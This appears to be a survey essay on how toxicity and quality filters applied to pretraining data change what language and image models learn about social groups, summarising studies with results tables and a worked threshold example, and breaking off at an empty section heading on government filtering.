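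Ordinary post-training gave mixed results. After fine-tuning on example answers, the model with 10% 4chan text scored 37.6 on ToxiGen, close to the 39.3 of the model without it. After direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the scores were 27.5 and 38.9. Toxicity after steering rose again when the share of 4chan text went above 10%.

These results fit the explanation that a concept is easier to control in a model trained on more examples of it, but Li, Chen and colleagues measured entanglement only in the tiny network. In the Olmo models, they measured probe accuracy and the effect of steering. They also did not compare the added 4chan text with an equal amount of other unusual text, so part of the benefit may have come from more varied training data.

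In one of their checks, the 50 vocabulary entries closest to the toxic direction included "Gay" and "rapper" for the model trained only on C4, and "Jew" and "Jews" for the 4chan model. Steering a model away from toxicity might also make it less likely to mention these groups. However, the probe learned from comments released by Jigsaw, and Dixon and colleagues had found that "gay" was heavily overrepresented in toxic comments of this sort. The link between these words and toxicity may come from the probe's training examples as much as from the model.

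The experiment is about toxicity. We would be inferring that a model's representation of a rarely mentioned social group also overlaps with other features, and inferring further that the model would treat the group worse as a result. Researchers could test the first inference by varying the amount of text about deaf people, for example, while holding the rest of the corpus fixed, and then measuring which other features overlap with the group's direction.

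### Borrowing from common concepts

Borrowing is easier to see in a model's answers. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) asked OLMo-7B to complete sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures would eat or wear. They then searched the model's training text for documents linking each item to each culture. If an item's link to one culture stood out from its links to the others, they counted the item as memorized for that culture.

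Generic items such as chicken, rice and jeans, which the model gave for at least half of the cultures, made up 79% of food responses and 91% of clothing responses. Items memorized for the culture in question made up only 4% of food responses and 1% of clothing responses, though for food this ranged from 42% for Mexico to none for Trinidad. Another 11% of food responses and 4% of clothing responses used an item memorized for a different culture, such as a kimono for someone from South Korea. The model tended to do this more for cultures with fewer documents about food (correlation of −0.52).

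Some of this borrowing is accurate. The method attributes biryani to India, so it counts the dish as borrowed when the model gives it for Pakistan, where it is also common. When several countries share a dish, the method can attribute it to whichever country the training text most distinctively links it to. The count is therefore better evidence of where the model's associations come from than of how often they are wrong.

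Borrowing can also happen when the model has read the right answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, give the example of a model that names Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. "North Korea" outweighs "singer", so the model gives the name that usually goes with the country. They trained models on artificial statements that shared most of their wording but had different answers, one of them between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. The rate at which the common answer replaced the rare one rose linearly with the logarithm of that ratio.

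This result matters for filters because it depends on a ratio, while the thresholds Merullo and colleagues found depend on a count. A filter that deletes 90% of all text at random lowers every count but leaves the ratios about the same. The invented filter A took crime news from half as common as first-person writing to four times as common. If overshadowing works the same way in ordinary prose, the model would be more likely to answer a question about the group's daily life with something from crime news. This would add to any harm from having less text. Nobody has tested whether a real filter has this effect.

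Researchers can distinguish overshadowing from missing knowledge by checking how highly a model ranks the correct answer when it confidently gives a wrong one. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) did this for questions about obscure entities and found that the correct answer typically ranked 16th among possible next tokens in Qwen-8B and 42nd in Mistral-7B. It was missing from the top 100 in 19% and 35% of cases, respectively, which looks more like missing knowledge. For common entities, the correct answer was usually much closer to the top, so the models had apparently learned it but ranked another answer higher.

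A model's associations with a name can also come from the most famous person with that name. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) found in *You are grounded!* that models completed "Donald is a" very differently from the same phrase with other names, and often more negatively, apparently because of Donald Trump. Further pretraining on different text seemed to reduce the effect, so it probably isn't permanent.

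### Repeating the few contexts seen

A model that has seen a name in only a few contexts may represent it in much the same way wherever it appears. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, placed 3,757 American first names in the same 1,000 sentences and ran them through four models of the time, including BERT and GPT-2. The rarer the name, the less its internal representation changed from one sentence to the next, with correlations between frequency and similarity across sentences ranging from −0.52 to −0.76. Names typical of women and minorities tended to be rarer. In C4, the median white male name appeared about 163,000 times and the median Hispanic female name about 13,000 times.

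They concluded that the models had overfitted rare names, relying too much on the few contexts seen in training. In an erratum (2022), Wolfe reported a bug in the calculation that was the main support for this conclusion, and the correlation was no longer significant after the fix. The finding that the models' representations of rare names vary less with context still stands, but it may be due to how the models split names into pieces. They split rare names into several pieces more often, and the representations of names split this way also varied less between sentences.

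The evidence that rare minority names have more unpleasant associations is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In BERT, the correlation between a name's frequency and its pleasantness was 0.49 when pleasantness was measured with one list of words, but −0.02 with a shorter list. In GPT-2, there was almost no correlation with either list. BERT also associated common female names with family more strongly than rare female names, so more text can strengthen a stereotype.

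A newer test asked models to choose between two names in a sentence. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they chose popular and stereotypically white names more often, but that popularity and race had less effect than gender, age and the order of the names. Depending on the model, the odds of choosing the first name were 2.5 to 22 times the odds of choosing the second. Rarity seems to make a name less likely to be chosen, but an audit that didn't vary the order could easily mismeasure the effect.

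The kind of statements a model is trained on may matter as much as how many there are. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) studies how models learn that members of a category share a feature, as in "airplanes are fast". A model that uses this knowledge flexibly should raise the probability of "fast" after "airplanes with strong engines are" and lower it after "airplanes with broken engines are". The paper tests 199 pairs of categories and features, including stereotypes about nationalities and genders, on two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 3.

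Differences in the training text explained little of the variation between pairs. The PMI between category and feature correlated significantly with flexible use in only one model, the largest Pythia, where the correlation was just 0.13. The pair "Japanese" and "hardworking" was among the three worst-handled in both families. Increasing model size didn't solve the problem either. The smallest Pythia model correctly raised its expectation in 82% of comparisons with a strengthening context, while the largest models did so in about half.

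To isolate the effect of wording, Mun and colleagues added facts about two invented categories, such as "valins are poor", to children's stories and trained a small model on the stories. In some versions, the added text only repeated the plain statement. In others, it gave examples, exceptions, or conditions that made the feature more or less likely, and one version mixed them all.

Plain repetition taught the model little beyond the rule itself. The model kept the association in irrelevant contexts 90% of the time, but strengthened it only 3% of the time when the context should have had that effect. With text that included conditions, these figures were 35% and 62%. Mixing the two kinds of text worked best overall, but the model still got only 51% of the comparisons right, about what guessing would achieve. These results don't show how to avoid stereotypes. But if a filter deletes accounts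 of particular people and keeps generalizations about their group, the model may learn a more rigid association even when the number of mentions stays the same.

Nadkarni and colleagues provide more direct evidence that context shapes what models associate with people. They found professions that the OLMo 2 models linked with one gender, swapped the pronouns in documents mentioning those professions, and reran 150 to 500 steps of pretraining. The models then relied less on the stereotype to determine whom a pronoun referred to. The number of documents was the same, so the change must have come from their content. However, the professions were common, and the researchers edited the text rather than filtering it.

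## What changes as a filter is made stricter?

A classifier with a small bias against one kind of text may do little harm at a lenient threshold and a lot at a strict one. Suppose a toxicity classifier gives crime reports about a group an average score of 30, and memoirs by its members an average of 40. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The corpus starts with equal numbers of each, and the filter deletes everything above the threshold:

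| Threshold | Crime reports kept | Memoirs kept | Crime reports left per memoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 99.9% | 97.7% | 1.0 |
| 50 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 1.2 |
| 40 | 84.1% | 50.0% | 1.7 |
| 30 | 50.0% | 15.9% | 3.2 |
| 20 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 7.0 |

The bias is ten points in every row, and only the threshold changes. These numbers are invented, and scores with a different spread would give a different table. Researchers have to train a new model at each threshold to find out how strictness affects real models.

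### Toxicity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.3

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources, quality and toxicity of the training text. For the toxicity experiments, they scored documents in C4 with the Perspective API and deleted those that scored above one of five thresholds. They used the version of C4 without its blocklist so they could test the blocklist separately. They also trained a model with an "inverse" filter, which deleted the least toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06.

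The researchers fine-tuned each model to answer questions and, separately, to detect toxic text. They also had the models continue prompts without any fine-tuning, and used Perspective to count toxic continuations. The last three columns give the percentage change from the model trained on all of C4:

| Filter | C4 kept | Answering questions | Detecting toxicity | Generating toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
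| Inverse | 92% | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| Blocklist | 79% | | −1.8 | −25.6 |

For prompts that mentioned a gender, race or religion, the average share of toxic continuations fell from 3.9% without a filter to 1.2% at the strictest threshold. This is a large benefit for the people the abuse would have targeted, although the average could hide differences between groups. Perspective scores determined both which training text was kept and which continuations counted as toxic, so the measured drop may overstate the improvement.

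The drawbacks grow more slowly at first. Detection gets only slightly worse as the threshold falls to 0.5, then drops sharply at 0.3. Most of that drop comes from DynaHate, a collection of hateful and harmless statements that people wrote to fool classifiers. On its hardest round, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while on ToxiGen it barely changed. A model trained on little abuse apparently still recognises typical abuse but misses more of the difficult cases.

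The classifier with a threshold of 0.7 reduced toxic output about as much as the blocklist did, but it deleted about a third less text (14% instead of 21%).

The inverse filter gave the best detection scores. Longpre and colleagues recommend it to developers whose models have to recognise abuse, and suggest reducing toxic output later, in post-training. The 4chan experiments also support this approach, because some exposure to abuse made a model easier to steer away from it.

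### Less text or different text?

Stricter filters also leave less text, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the drop in question answering. They appear to have trained every model for the same number of steps, about 185 billion tokens. If so, the models with strict filters trained for just as long, but on less distinct text and with more repetition. The paper doesn't include a model trained on a random 61% of C4, which would help show how much of the drop comes from having less text.

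In another experiment, they removed one kind of source at a time from the Pile, a corpus that combines 22 sources. Removing code and mathematics, 19% of the corpus, lowered question-answering scores by 0.1%. Removing academic papers, 13%, raised them by 0.2%. Removing the pages from Common Crawl, 27%, lowered them by 4.8%. The kind of text removed seems to matter more than the amount. But with only one model per setting, a difference of a few tenths of a percent could easily be chance.

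### Whose text becomes harder to predict

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, filtered C4 at thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. These aren't directly comparable with Longpre's thresholds, though they look far stricter. Only 0.6% of the documents in Welbl's copy of C4 scored 0.5 or more, whereas Longpre's threshold of 0.5 deleted 24% of the text. The difference may have several causes. Welbl's copy had already been through the blocklist, Longpre's percentages seem to count tokens rather than documents, and Jigsaw kept changing Perspective. A developer who copies a threshold from a paper therefore can't assume that it will delete a similar share of their own data.

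Welbl and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model at each setting. In the table, the "least toxic" C4 documents are those that scored below 0.1, and the "most toxic" are those that scored at least 0.5. The last column gives the share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts.

| Threshold | Documents kept | Loss on least toxic text | Loss on most toxic text | Loss on Wikipedia | Toxic prompts continued toxically |
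|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 | 87% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 | 56% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 | 41% |

The mildest filter had the best trade-off. It deleted 15% of the documents and produced more than half of the total reduction in toxicity, with almost no effect on predictions of harmless text. It mainly worsened predictions of toxic text, which is partly what a developer wants. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 deleted another 35% of the original documents and worsened predictions of ordinary text much more. At 0.05, the model predicted C4 about as well as a model less than a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, below the smaller model's 41.9%.

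The damage differed between groups. Welbl and colleagues tested the models on Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors and about Americans of four ethnic backgrounds, and on tweets in African American English and white-aligned English. They compared each filtered model with the unfiltered one on the same text, so that differences in how hard the subjects are to predict wouldn't distort the comparison. Filtering raised the loss on every set, but more for actresses than for actors, more for minority ethnic groups than for European Americans, and more for African American English than for white-aligned English.

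The unfiltered model's weaknesses would have been a poor guide to who would lose most:

| Text | Unfiltered model's loss |
|---|---|
| About female actors | 3.414 |
| About male actors | 3.412 |
| About Hispanic Americans | 3.46 |
| About European Americans | 3.68 |
| Tweets in African American English | 5.53 |
| Tweets in white-aligned English | 4.77 |

Filtering widened an existing gap between the two dialects and created one for actors, where there had been almost none. Of the four ethnic sets, text about Hispanic Americans was the easiest to predict before filtering, but it was also where filtering worsened the model's predictions most. An auditor who tested only the unfiltered model would have had no reason to worry about that set.

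The sentences about actors and ethnic groups come from an encyclopedia, so the effect isn't limited to abusive or informal writing. Having less training text would raise the loss everywhere, but it might raise it more for scarce kinds of text. Welbl and colleagues didn't train on random samples the same size as the filtered data, which would have separated the effect of having less text from the effect of which text the filter removed.

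### Smaller toxicity scores and misleading losses

The strictest filter made the model worse at predicting African American English, but human raters confirmed that it reduced toxic output after prompts in both that dialect and white-aligned English. They judged 11% of the unfiltered model's continuations toxic after prompts in African American English, and 10% after prompts in white-aligned English. With the filter, the figures fell to 2% and 4%. There were only 100 samples per setting, so the difference between 2% and 4% isn't reliable. Perspective still rated the African American English continuations as more toxic than the white-aligned English ones.

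Perspective's mistakes also make up a larger share of what it flags as the filter gets stricter. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of those from the model filtered at 0.05. One of the researchers read 50 continuations as a rough check and considered 34% toxic, 32% harmless and the rest unclear. A developer who keeps tightening the filter to lower Perspective's score may end up removing its false alarms rather than abuse.

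Filtering the output of the unfiltered model worked better than any training filter used alone. It reduced the share of toxic prompts with a toxic continuation from 87% to 31%. One version, which picks the least toxic of four attempts, raised the loss on text about each gender and ethnic group by at most 0.13. These small increases don't establish that the method affects all groups equally, because Welbl and colleagues prove that an output filter can be severely biased without the loss showing it.

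Suppose an output filter rejects almost everything on one subject and accepts such a document with probability ε, which is very small. For a document of n tokens, the loss per token rises by at most

−ln ε / n

If ε is one in 100 million and the document has 1,000 tokens, the increase is at most 0.018. The filtered model would almost never write about the subject, but its loss would hardly change, because rejection adds to the loss once per document and that increase is averaged over all the tokens. The proof covers output filters, but Welbl and colleagues advise similar caution with training filters. A small gap in loss between groups doesn't show that a filter treats them alike, though a large gap is good evidence that it treats them differently.

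### Quality thresholds

Longpre's quality experiments gave nearly the opposite results. The researchers used the classifier from PaLM, a Google language model, which scores how closely a page resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. They deleted the lowest-quality pages at four thresholds, and again measured changes from a model trained on all of C4:

| C4 kept | Answering questions | Questions about books | Detecting toxicity | Generating toxicity |
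|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | +2.5 | −2.2 | −0.1 | +7.3 |
| 84% | +1.0 | −4.0 | +1.1 | +10.4 |
| 73% | +1.2 | −3.5 | +1.2 | +11.1 |
| 46% | +0.7 | −6.7 | +1.8 | +9.6 |

Question answering improved most with the mildest filter, but was still slightly better than the baseline when a stricter filter deleted more than half of the text. Here too, losing text did not in itself make the model worse. Questions about books were the exception, even though the classifier was trained with books as examples of good text.

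The increase in toxic output is less surprising given that pages with high and low quality scores in the corpora contained similar amounts of profanity, and that highly toxic documents scored above average for quality. In the Pile, this is partly because books combine careful prose with swearing and sex.

Some of the increase may be noise, however. An inverse quality filter, which removed the best pages instead of the worst, also raised toxic output, by 9.7%, so the baseline score may have been low by chance. Longpre and colleagues report two slightly different sets of scores for a model trained on all of C4, one with the toxicity results and one with the quality results. If the other set is used as the baseline, the increases from the four quality filters shrink to between 3% and 6%. The evidence that quality filters fail to reduce toxic output is therefore stronger than the evidence that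 they increase it.

A stricter quality filter doesn't necessarily bring the remaining text closer to the reference texts either. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (first titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*), Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained 350-million-parameter models on increasingly strict selections from RedPajama-V2. That corpus has 32 trillion tokens, so no model had to train on the same text twice, and repetition can't explain the results as it might in Longpre's experiments.

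Stricter selection generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science test. But for most reference sets, the models' predictions of the reference texts improved at first and then got worse as selection became stricter. For two sets, OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest selections led to worse predictions than no filter.

The explanation is that a quality classifier learns to tell reference texts from ordinary web pages. If it does this perfectly, its score for a document x is

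score(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of the document in the reference set and on the web. Suppose family stories make up 4% of the reference set and 8% of the web, and chemistry lessons make up 1% and 0.05%. If the documents of each kind are otherwise alike, a family story scores 4/12, or 0.33, and a chemistry lesson 1/1.05, or 0.95. A developer who raises the threshold to 0.5 loses all the family stories, although they are four times as common as chemistry lessons in the texts the developer chose as good.

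To check this explanation, Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile into ten parts according to the classifier's scores. As selection became stricter, the models steadily improved at predicting the highest-scoring part and became much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring part, which most resembles ordinary web writing. They may well also become worse at predicting memoirs and community forums, but the study doesn't test this.

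### When looser filters win

The best threshold also depends on the size of the model and how long it trains. Mohri and colleagues compared filters that kept very different shares of their Common Crawl sample. A rule that requires common English words kept 50% of the tokens, a language filter 28%, a standard set of rules 13%, and a full pipeline with a quality classifier 2.1%. With a sample of 670 million tokens, the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign of ever doing better when trained on the unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text after enough training.

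The larger the sample, the more passes a billion-parameter model needed to overtake the same model trained on the version filtered by standard rules. It needed about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three through 2 billion, and ten through 10 billion. A threshold that suits a small trial model may therefore be too strict for the large one a developer trains later.

In another test, Mohri and colleagues added web documents with their words shuffled to the training data. Most of these additions improved a 330-million-parameter model's predictions of normal text once it had trained for long enough. Shuffling destroys the grammar but leaves "France" and "Paris" in the same document. If that is why the documents helped, a model can learn which words tend to occur together, which is what PMI measures, even from a page that any quality filter would reject as gibberish.

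These results don't show that large models can safely be trained on unfiltered text. The filters in the comparison weren't designed to remove abuse, and Mohri and colleagues expect harm from text that looks normal but is wrong, such as many pages that give Copenhagen as the capital of France. They think such pages are rare. In a small check of four academic subjects, web documents that supported the correct answer to a test question outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least 12 to 1. There may be much less text correcting false generalisations about a small group, so this result is little reassurance about stereotypes.

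### How Apertus set its thresholds

A developer can set the share of documents to delete instead of a cutoff score, as Hernández-Cano and colleagues did with 5% for Apertus. A fixed share keeps the number of documents deleted predictable even when scores are higher in one language than in another.

The toxicity filter covered less of the training text than that figure suggests. The developers didn't apply it to FineWeb-Edu or to another educational selection, DCLM-Edu, because they considered both already filtered. In the first stage of training, all the English web text came from FineWeb-Edu, so none of it went through the toxicity filter. Longpre's results are a reason to doubt that a quality filter can replace a toxicity filter, although they come from a different classifier. For languages outside the 20 with the most text, the developers used web pages without quality or toxicity filtering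 because they had so little text in those languages.

The Apertus developers also made the quality filters stricter during training. They began with English pages that scored at least 2 out of 5 for educational value, roughly a third of FineWeb. After 5 trillion tokens, they raised the threshold for the larger model to 3, which keeps about a tenth, and added other selected pages. For the 20 languages with the most text, they kept the best third until 12 trillion tokens and the best tenth after that. Early training therefore covers a wider range of text, including some that is not used again. That might preserve some knowledge of the contexts that the stricter filter removes, or later training might overwrite it.

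### What happens to a particular group or person

None of these threshold studies counted how many documents about a given person, group or place remained at each setting, or sorted those documents by context. Welbl and colleagues came closest, but they measured only how well the models predicted text about a few broad groups. A higher loss on biographies of Hispanic Americans doesn't show whether the model now links Hispanic Americans more strongly with crime or has just learned less about them.

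Once researchers have labelled the documents about a group by context, they can count how many of each kind remain at every threshold without training a model. They could then train one model on leniently filtered data, one on strictly filtered data, and one on a random sample the same size as the strictly filtered set. A difference between the last two models would come from which documents the filter removed rather than how many.

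In the invented example, a group that starts with only 60 memoirs would have about 59 left at the most lenient threshold and one or two at the strictest.

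## Does filtering make models treat groups differently?

Welbl and colleagues found that filtering worsened a model's predictions of text about some groups more than others, which is one form of different treatment. A model can also finish a sentence with a stereotype, change the subject when a group comes up, or leave a group out of a picture or an answer that could have included it. The most direct test is to train two models that differ only in the filter and compare how they behave, but few teams have done this to study particular groups.

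### Removing every mention of a group

Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues (2026), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, came closest with text. They made edited copies of the June 2023 English Wikipedia. For some copies, they removed sentences that a classifier flagged as stereotyping a particular group. For others, they removed every sentence that mentioned the group, much as a blocklist of group names would. They did this in turn for women, men, Black people, white people, Christians and Muslims. They then trained two small models on each copy, TinyBERT (14 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million).

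Their main test, StereoSet, gives a model sentences with a gap and two ways to fill it, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. The score is roughly the percentage of sentences for which the model finds the stereotype more likely, so 50 is neutral. These are the scores with and without the sentences that mention Muslims:

| Stereotypes about | TinyBERT, all text | TinyBERT, Muslims removed | GPT-2, all text | GPT-2, Muslims removed |
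|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 64.28 | 57.06 | 55.99 | 53.93 |
| Christians | 60.19 | 61.42 | 60.27 | 56.75 |
| Women | 51.53 | 52.56 | 56.27 | 54.74 |
| Men | 51.80 | 52.34 | 56.97 | 58.55 |
| Black people | 53.17 | 53.00 | 55.59 | 55.37 |
| White people | 53.43 | 54.85 | 54.14 | 53.93 |

The score for Muslims moved towards 50 in both models. In TinyBERT, the score for Christians rose away from 50, which Zheng and colleagues give as an example of a side effect. But the Christian scores in their tables mostly differ in steps of about 1.2 points, so the whole rise may come from one test sentence. In GPT-2, the same removal lowered the Christian score by 3.5 points.

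Side effects of this kind were more often good than bad. Across six removals in each of two models, 42 of the 60 scores for groups other than the one removed moved closer to 50, and 18 moved further away. The removed group's own score moved closer to 50 in ten of 12 cases. The two exceptions were women and men in TinyBERT, whose scores started near 50 and overshot it.

Many of these shifts could be noise. Zheng and colleagues trained each model once, with one random seed, and they say they can report only the direction of changes. In another experiment, they swapped the words for men and women throughout the text before training GPT-2. The swap should have barely changed what the model read about Christians or Muslims, but the scores for all six groups fell, most by less than two points. The researchers treat such shifts as further side effects, but the shifts could equally be ordinary variation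 between training runs. The team could measure that variation by retraining on the unedited text several times.

StereoSet is also a questionable measure of prejudice. One of its items is "A good schoolgirl ___ her homework everyday", with "does" as the stereotype and "misses" as its opposite. A model may assign "does" a higher probability because of the word "good" rather than because of a stereotype about schoolgirls.

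The second benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, measures which of two nearly identical sentences a model rates as more likely. The sentences usually differ in the group they mention. When GPT-2 was trained without any sentences about Christians, its score for religion rose from 43.8 to 68.6, a change in 26 of the 105 pairs. On StereoSet, the same model's score for Christians had improved from 60.3 to 54.3. A likely reason for the rise on CrowS-Pairs is that a model trained on almost no text containing the word "Christian" assigns a low probability to any sentence with that word. It therefore rates the sentence about another religion as more likely, and the test usually counts that sentence as the stereotyped one. Removing sentences about Muslims lowered the score to 36.2, which fits this explanation. A higher score on CrowS-Pairs can therefore reflect unfamiliarity with one group rather than prejudice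 against another.

In the published tables, TinyBERT's CrowS-Pairs baseline is the same in every set-up, however much text the edited models trained on, so part of each difference from the baseline may come from retraining. Two different treatments also have identical StereoSet results to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.

Individual completions can be more striking than the averages. After training on text with the sentences flagged as stereotyping men removed, TinyBERT gave "racist" a much higher probability than "inclusive" in the sentence "Todd was white and ___", although its overall score for white people had risen by only 0.2 points.

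Zheng and colleagues also trained a much larger model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, further on Wikipedia without mentions of women. The score for women fell from 70.7 to 66.3, while the scores for Black people and Christians rose by 1.3 points each. They appear to have compared this model with the original Llama 2 rather than with a copy trained further on all of Wikipedia, so the extra Wikipedia text could explain some of the change.

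### Women in DALL·E 2's training images

The evidence from images is clearer, because OpenAI compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one. In 2022, the company removed sexual and violent pictures from the training data of DALL·E 2, an image generator. To check the filters, it trained two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with and without those pictures, as *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes. The filtered version generally produced less violent and explicit material. But when asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew more men than women, and the filtered version drew men almost exclusively.

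This is omission. The prompt mentions neither sex, and the model leaves women out.

The researchers then counted words in the captions and found that the filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%, so "woman" became about 9% rarer relative to "man". OpenAI suggests two causes: the dataset may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may have been biased. Its later *DALL·E 3 System Card* also cites sexualised images of women and biases that a filter's classifier may have learned.

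A 9% drop seems too small to explain a shift from mostly men to nearly all men. The filters may have removed a larger share of pictures of women at work than of pictures of women in general, or the model may exaggerate majorities in its training data. OpenAI didn't publish how many images it generated for the prompt, so we can't tell how large or reliable the effect was.

The filters removed about 5% of the images, and most of the removed images didn't break OpenAI's content policy. OpenAI set strict thresholds because it thought teaching a model something later was easier than making it forget.

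### How OpenAI computed the weights

OpenAI kept the filters and gave some of the remaining images more weight in training. It built a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, starting from even odds. Each image x in the filtered dataset then received the weight

weight(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. Training multiplies the loss on that image by 4, which is much like showing it to the model four times.

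Filtering multiplies each kind of image's share of the dataset by its keep rate divided by the overall keep rate. An accurate weight reverses this by dividing the overall keep rate by the keep rate for that kind. In OpenAI's example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. The overall keep rate is 37.5%, so cats get a weight of 37.5 / 50, or 0.75, and dogs get 37.5 / 25, or 1.5. Each remaining dog counts twice as much as each remaining cat, which restores the even split.

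This works only if the classifier is imperfect. A classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give every surviving image the same weight, which would correct nothing. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that could detect broad categories, such as pictures of women, but could not identify exactly which pictures the filter would reject.

Fine-tuning the filtered GLIDE model with these weights made it behave much more like the unfiltered model on the prompts that had shown a bias. When each caption was counted by its image's weight, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their unfiltered values. However, the unfiltered model also drew more men than women as chief executives, and the method doesn't correct that imbalance.

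Weights also can't restore a context that the filter removed completely, because they only apply to examples still in the data. If only a few photographs of deaf surgeons remain, for example, large weights could lead the model to memorise and reproduce them. OpenAI found this problem elsewhere in the same project, where its models memorised and reproduced pictures that had many near-copies in the training data.

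### Filters that compare images with captions

DALL·E 2's filters screened for harmful pictures, but other developers filter image data for quality, usually with CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches its image. *Who's in and who's out?*, by Hong, Agnew and colleagues, audited this method on 12.8 million image-caption pairs from DataComp, a public benchmark. The filter keeps the highest-scoring 30% of pairs.

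Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words. They didn't necessarily pass less often than captions in general, because captions that mention people can have high pass rates. Of the captions containing "woman" or "women", 61% passed, twice the overall rate. Language probably explains much of this difference. In a sample of 100,000 captions, 48% of those in English passed, which implies that English grew from 36% of the data to about 57%.

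The results for the images themselves are less favourable to women, as filtering widened the gap between male and female faces. Hong and colleagues used Amazon's face recognition software to label about 11,000 images that each contained one face. There were 42.1% more male faces than female ones before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. A second labelling method also showed the gap growing, but the gaps were smaller and work out at 26% before filtering and 39% after.

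Images of girls and young women passed the filter more often than images of boys and young men, but images of older women passed less often than images of older men. According to the second labelling method, images of Black people passed most often and images of Asian people least often. Both methods infer gender or race from faces and make mistakes, so small differences between groups are uncertain.

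The audit also comes close to measuring keep rates by context, which none of the text audits did. Hong and colleagues compared how often captions containing a given word passed the filter when they also contained a term for women or a term for men. Captions with "queen", "girl" or "valentines" passed more often with a term for women, while those with "technology", "career" or "person" passed more often with a term for men. A filter can skew associations in this way without having any rule about gender. However, the researchers picked the words with the widest gaps from a long list, so some of those gaps will be due to chance.

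The audit covers data, not trained models. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter et al., 2025) partly fills this gap by testing 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. The tests measured how closely each model associates groups with pleasant or unpleasant words and pictures. The choice of dataset predicted these associations better than the model's design or size did, and models trained on carefully filtered datasets tended to show stronger bias. Bias was stronger with filters that used a neural network than with simple rules.

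But their measure of bias includes more than social groups. Some of the tests check whether a model associates flowers with pleasantness more than insects, or musical instruments more than weapons, and more accurate models scored higher on both. A filter that makes a model better at recognising things could therefore raise the total bias score without making the model more prejudiced. In the tests on gender, better performance went with more positive associations for men, which better recognition explains less easily. The datasets also differ in size and source, and although the analysis controls for size, it can't separate the effect of filtering from the effects of other differences between datasets.

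### Models that change the subject

For language models, the clearest evidence of avoidance comes from methods that developers apply after pretraining. Xu and colleagues used four methods to make a pretrained GPT-2 model less toxic. One fine-tuned the model on harmless comments. Two steered its choice of words, using either a toxicity classifier or a second language model. The fourth generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic. Only fine-tuning resembles a pretraining filter, because it changes the text the model is trained on.

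All four methods reduced toxicity, but they also made the model worse at predicting harmless tweets, especially those that mentioned minorities or used African American English. Classifier steering multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The tweets in the two dialects were matched versions of each other, so subject matter can't explain the gap between the dialects.

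Stronger treatment widened that gap. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. When Xu and colleagues strengthened one steering method, the ratio rose to almost 400. That ratio is a poor guide to how a usable system would behave, because at such settings the model predicts all text badly. The team used a much weaker setting when it compared the methods' perplexity.

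The researchers then gave the models the first halves of 100 tweets and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with those of the untreated model. All four treated models tended to drift off topic with prompts in African American English, more so than with prompts in white-aligned English. For example, given a prompt about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, the fine-tuned model continued with "in a dress because I'm in my 60s". Some of the crowdworkers may not have known the dialect well, which would make their judgements of relevance less reliable, as it does with judgements of toxicity.

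Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to biased toxicity labels in the Jigsaw comments, which all four methods use. A pretraining filter built on the same labels could plausibly cause similar avoidance, but by removing text, whereas three of the four methods act directly on the words a model produces. The model in this study had already read the unfiltered text, so it could have continued the prompts, but the treatment made it less likely to do so.

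### When a government does the filtering

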